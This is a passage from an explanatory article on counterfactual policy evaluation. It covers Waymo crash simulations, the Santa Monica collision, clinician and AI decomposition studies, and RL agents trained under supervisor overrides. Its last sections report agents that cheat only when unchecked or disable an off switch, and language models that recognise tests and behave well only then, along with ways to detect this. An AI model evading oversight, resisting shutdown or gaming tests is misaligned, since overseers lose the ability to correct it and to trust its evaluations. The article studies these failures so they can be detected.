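The game has several Nash equilibria, which are sets of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own. In one, nobody goes to university and the firm hires them anyway. In another, everybody goes, because the firm is too likely to turn away anyone who doesn't. The answer to a question about the game is therefore often a set of values:

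| Situation | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 3.5, 4 or 5 |
| We learn that the worker went to university | 3.5 or 4 |
| Somebody makes the worker go, and the firm doesn't know | −1.5 to 3.5 |
| A lottery sends half the workers, and the firm doesn't know | 1.75 to 4.25 |
| A lottery sends half the workers, and the firm knows | 4.25 |

Hammond and colleagues don't calculate the outcome of the secret lottery, but it follows from the same payoffs. The last two rows differ only in whether the firm knows about the lottery, so comparing them shows the effect of that knowledge most clearly. A firm that knows about the lottery realizes that attending university no longer indicates a worker's type, so it ignores university and hires everyone. A firm that doesn't know keeps its old rule and may reject half the workers for no reason.

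Calculations like these need an assumption about how the others choose. This example assumes that each side does the best it can against the other. Hammond and colleagues allow other assumptions, including that agents settle for a good enough result. Warehouse staff probably don't calculate an equilibrium, so watching how staff behave around slow robots elsewhere seems a better way to predict their response than solving a game.

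In practice, only some people know about a change. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework so that each agent responds only to the interventions it can see. If half of the people the robot meets are staff who know it is slow and half are visitors who don't, its average risk might be 0.075. The chance of a clean run would be 0.791, which is still a gain of 0.062.

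None of this requires a new formula in PCFTL, because the value of slow@0.P=?(G[0,3] clean) follows from the MDP's probabilities. But a single MDP has one set of probabilities for slow crossings, so a modeller who expects people to respond needs a separate MDP for each policy.

### Effects that pass through other agents

The manager may also want to know how much of the −0.024 comes from the robot and how much from the people. This takes one more number, the risk of a fast robot among people who step out. If it is 0.20, the chances of a clean run are:

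| | People keep back | People step out |
|---|---|---|
| Fast robot | 0.729 | 0.512 |
| Slow robot | 0.885 | 0.705 |

The change moves the warehouse from the top left to the bottom right, and its total effect can be divided between the robot and the people in two ways. If the robot changes first, it contributes +0.156 and the people contribute −0.180. If the people change first, they contribute −0.217 and the robot contributes +0.193. Both pairs add up to −0.024. Adding the two first steps, +0.156 and −0.217, gives the wrong total, −0.061, because stepping out is more dangerous in front of a fast robot.

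In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) use the second order to explain what a different action would have done in a recorded run. Their example is a version of the sepsis simulation in which an AI system recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. In one run the treatment failed, and they estimate that it would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and, instead of ventilation, given drugs to raise blood pressure. Of this, 0.446 comes from the change in the patient's condition and 0.374 from the different decisions that the clinician and the AI would have made afterwards, so the 0.82 includes the effect of later treatments as well as that of the drugs.

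An earlier paper by the same group, *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023), isolates the part that passes through one chosen agent. To find how much of the effect of a different AI recommendation passes through the clinician, it compares three versions of the run:

1. The AI makes the different recommendation, and everyone responds naturally.
2. Everything happens as recorded.
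3. The AI's actions are the recorded ones, but the clinician's later actions are copied from the first version.

The clinician's part is the difference in outcome between the third version and the second. A simpler method would hold the AI's later actions fixed and let the clinician respond only to the new recommendation. That method always gives a score of zero to clinicians who ignore the recommendation and decide by looking at the patient, even when the recommendation changed the patient's condition and so changed what they did next.

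Triantafyllou and colleagues collected alternative actions that would have turned a failed treatment into a success with probability at least 0.8. When trust in the AI was fairly high, close to 40% of the AI's actions in this set had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician's actions. In those cases, the new recommendation helped mostly because it led the clinician to act differently, so the recommended treatment itself may not have been better. The 40% applies only to actions with very large effects in failed runs, a small and unusual selection.

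These figures also depend on a causal assumption called noise monotonicity, which requires that the possible results can be ordered so that a higher noise value never moves the result backwards, as in the robot's bump equation. Under this assumption, each question about a recorded run has a single answer instead of a range. But someone has to choose the order, and when Triantafyllou and colleagues deliberately chose wrong ones in a simulation with a known answer, some of the errors were large.

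### Fatal crashes with a different driver

Road driving is the best-documented practical case, because companies want to know what would happen if software replaced human drivers. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) addresses this question using fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, ran a taxi service. Waymo left out crashes that its cars could not have faced, such as those outside its operating area (Waymo, *Replaying real life*, 2021). The simulations covered 72 crashes, 20 of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist (Claims Journal, 2021).

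In 52 simulations the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, 9to5Google reported, and no crash happened in any of them. When it replaced the other driver, who had to respond to the first driver's mistake, it avoided 82% of the crashes. Trent Victor, then Waymo's director of safety research, said the study helped validate the company's belief that replacing human drivers would improve road safety.

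The 82% is better evidence of the software's skill than the 52 crashes are. In those 52, the software obeyed the rules of the road, so the dangerous situation usually never arose, and a sober, patient human would have avoided many of those crashes too.

But neither number measures the effect of the change in policy. The study reviewed only runs that ended in a death, so no replacement could have done worse. It could not have detected any crashes the software might cause in situations that human drivers handle easily.

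A reconstruction describes how other road users behaved around the original driver. If the software drives more slowly than that driver did, its car reaches the junction later and may miss the other car purely because of timing. Scanlon and colleagues developed a method for aligning the simulated car with the reconstructed crash, which deals with timing. But we can't tell from the crash record how a driver or pedestrian would have reacted to a car that behaved differently.

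### If the safety driver had not taken over

For several years Waymo tested its cars with a trained safety driver at the wheel. When the driver took over to avoid a crash, nobody saw what the software would have done. The nominal policy is the software plus the safety driver, and the intervention policy is the software alone.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company filled the gap for its cars in the Phoenix area:

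1. The simulator starts the driving software from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, and gives it the recorded sensor data. It uses the software version that was running that day.
2. It checks whether the simulated car would at any point have occupied the same space as another road user's recorded position.
3. If so, it simulates how the other road user would have responded. A car behind might have braked, for example.

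The data covered 6.1 million miles in 2019 and 2020, with 18 crashes and 29 near-misses, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo autonomous vehicle simulation car crash deaths*.

This comparison is better than the fatal crashes in one respect, because it covers ordinary driving and can reveal cases where the software alone would have done worse. It covers only the few seconds after each takeover, which is too short for anyone to form new habits.

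However, the order of the steps introduces a bias. The simulator models other people's responses only when the first pass predicts a collision, so those responses can remove collisions from the count but never add any. For example, suppose a safety driver brakes and a waiting cyclist sets off. If the software had kept driving, the cyclist might have hesitated or swerved into the car's path. But if the simulated car doesn't overlap with the cyclist's recorded positions, the simulator counts no collision and doesn't model the swerve. The recorded sensor data also fit the simulated car's situation less well the further it gets from the path the safety driver took.

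*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the responses come from a model of normal human behaviour, which Waymo built from its own and published research. Waymo also wrote that neither simulation nor real driving was enough by itself to decide that a car was ready.

### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 in the morning on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), which Waymo published a few days later, reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also compares the car's driving with a hypothetical policy, that of a fully attentive human driver. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, such a driver "in this same situation" would have hit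 her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated the safety benefit of its software. If the model is right, the difference is large, because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph.

The comparison's weak point is the phrase "same situation". *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), a study of Waymo's software, divides crash avoidance into staying out of dangerous situations and responding well once in one. Its human model, NIEON, is an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the danger. The model covers only the response, because the simulation keeps the software's own driving until the danger appears. The simulated human therefore also comes past the school at 17 mph.

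Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects to this in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* He takes Waymo's statement to be in the spirit of NIEON, and argues that a careful driver who sees double-parked cars and children at school drop-off slows down before any child runs out. He also told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

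A rough calculation shows how much depends on the approach speed. Assume that both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, and that the human starts to brake 0.7 seconds after the child appears. Waymo's two impact speeds then imply a delay of about 0.4 seconds for the software. If the child had appeared at the same distance, the impact speeds would have been:

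| Approach speed | Waymo's software | Attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops in time | 9 mph |
| 13 mph | stops in time | stops in time |

A human with the slower reactions would have avoided the child completely by approaching at 13 mph, and changing the assumed reaction time to 0.5 or 1 second hardly alters that speed. Waymo's claim therefore depends mainly on the approach speed, which is an input to the model and not something it predicts. A typical human may not have driven as slowly as 13 mph. Many drivers go faster than 17 mph near schools, and Waymo's comparison may well understate its advantage over them.

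The official accounts don't rule out either view. In March, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, published preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). It places the crash in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of one with a 15 mph limit. The car was well under the limit where it hit her, but 17 mph would have been too fast in the 15 mph zone. The girl had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between her car and a large SUV in front of it. The board had not yet determined the cause.

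The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened its own investigation five days after the crash. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time, the place and the children nearby. Waymo's comparison held that part of the policy fixed. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the regulator, told Axios that Waymo should release the video to show what the child was doing before she emerged. Local opinion was divided. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* quotes a parent and street-safety advocate who wanted more Waymo cars on the roads, and the Teamsters union, which wanted the company's permit suspended.

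A human model that copies the software's earlier driving also produces a benchmark that changes when the software does. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a new software release tested in a programme of more than 13,000 scenarios. The new release braked earlier, slowing down in some situations where the old one would have driven past, and it had more simulated collisions. It looked hardly any worse against the human model, partly because its new behaviour also changed the time at which the simulated human began to react. The release still met the acceptance criteria. When comparing two releases, it is safer to compare their own collision rates as well.

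None of these studies covers the slow kind of response seen in the aisle robot example. If pedestrians learn that robotaxis always brake, some may cross in front of them more freely. A simulation based on how people behave around human drivers would miss this change, but crash rates from streets where robotaxis are already common would reflect it.

### Agents trained while somebody overrides them

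The agent can also respond if it keeps learning after the change. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose chosen action is sometimes replaced before it takes effect, for example by a human supervisor. Whether the agent learns to work around the supervisor depends on the training algorithm.

They tested four algorithms on a small task. The agent chooses between a simulated job and a real one, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. Both jobs have a flaw that lets the agent get more reward by cheating. The simulated job gives a reward of 0 for honest work and 1 for cheating, and the real one gives 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in the real job, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulated one. If the policy would cheat there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

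| Algorithm | Job chosen | In the simulated job | In the real job | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | real | cheats | tries to cheat, aborted | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | real | cheats | tries to cheat, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulated | cheats | tries to cheat, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | real | works honestly | cheats | 2.7 |

The rewards follow from the payoffs. An agent that always worked honestly in the real job would average a reward of 1.8. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs.

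Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming the agent can take the best action at every later step. It therefore learns the policy that would be best without a supervisor, and the supervisor catches it every time. Virtual Sarsa also fails to account for the supervisor, because it assumes that the agent's next chosen action will be carried out. Empirical Sarsa learns from the actions actually carried out. It predicts the abort in the real job and avoids that job, but it doesn't learn to behave differently within it. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep the ones that get the most reward, so they find the policy that behaves well only while the supervisor is checking.

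This gives the two kinds of intervention a second use. With no supervisor, the best policy for an agent trained by evolution strategies is to choose the real job and cheat, which it does in 90% of runs. If we add the supervisor and leave the policy alone, successful cheating in the real job falls to zero, so a test on the finished agent would make the supervisor look perfect. If we then let the agent train with the supervisor in place, successful cheating in the real job goes back up to 90%.

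Ignoring overrides isn't always desirable. In two other small tasks, an agent trained with Q-learning left its off switch alone but drank whisky that made its later actions random. An agent trained with evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Langlois and Everitt conclude that developers can choose an algorithm to suit the kind of override they expect. Their proofs are for agents that store a separate value for every state and action, so they don't show how a large neural network would behave.

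### Agents that recognise a test

The last policy in the table would pass every check its supervisor makes, because it can tell the simulated job from the real one. A capable language model could do the same using unintended clues, such as an implausible company name or a file system that contains only the files for the job.

Suppose a language model again controls the aisle robot, driving it slowly when it detects a test and fast otherwise. The model detects 80% of tests and never classifies real work as a test. An alternative policy always drives slowly in two aisles and fast in the third.

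| Chance of a clean run | In tests | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises tests | 0.854 | 0.729 |
| Slow in two aisles | 0.829 | 0.829 |

Testing ranks the two policies in the wrong order. Each policy is the same in both columns, but the state differs because test situations contain a clue that real ones lack. Restoring a recorded state exactly, as in the re-runs of language-model agents, therefore helps, provided the record comes from real use and the restored copy adds no new clues.

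A developer with access to a model's internal calculations can try to measure the problem directly. Usually, they find a pattern of internal activity that is stronger when the model reads obvious tests than when it reads ordinary requests, and subtract that pattern while the model repeats the test. If the model then misbehaves more often, it was probably behaving better earlier because it recognised the test.

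Interfering with a model's internal activity can also make the model behave erratically, so the comparison needs a control. For this, the developer can subtract a random pattern of the same size. Suppose the robot's model drives fast in 20% of test rounds normally, in 25% with a random pattern removed and in 70% with the test-recognition pattern removed. The relevant difference is then 45 percentage points, measured from the 25% rate rather than the normal 20%.

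In this example, the rate to expect in use is 100%, not 70%. The rate in use can be higher than the rate after subtraction because the subtraction may leave some recognition in place. It can also be lower, because the subtracted pattern may carry other information. Tests often involve danger or temptation, and if the pattern partly represents "something is wrong here", removing it makes the model less careful than it would be in a real emergency. The rate also depends on the mix of situations, and a test designed to provoke misbehaviour contains far more temptation than a normal working day.

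Finding no difference is harder to interpret. It could mean that recognizing a test doesn't affect the model's behaviour, or that the developer subtracted the wrong pattern. Checking whether the model still mentions being tested helps somewhat, but a model can stop mentioning tests and still behave as if it is in one. A more convincing check is to train a copy of the model to behave differently in tests and confirm that the subtraction exposes the difference.
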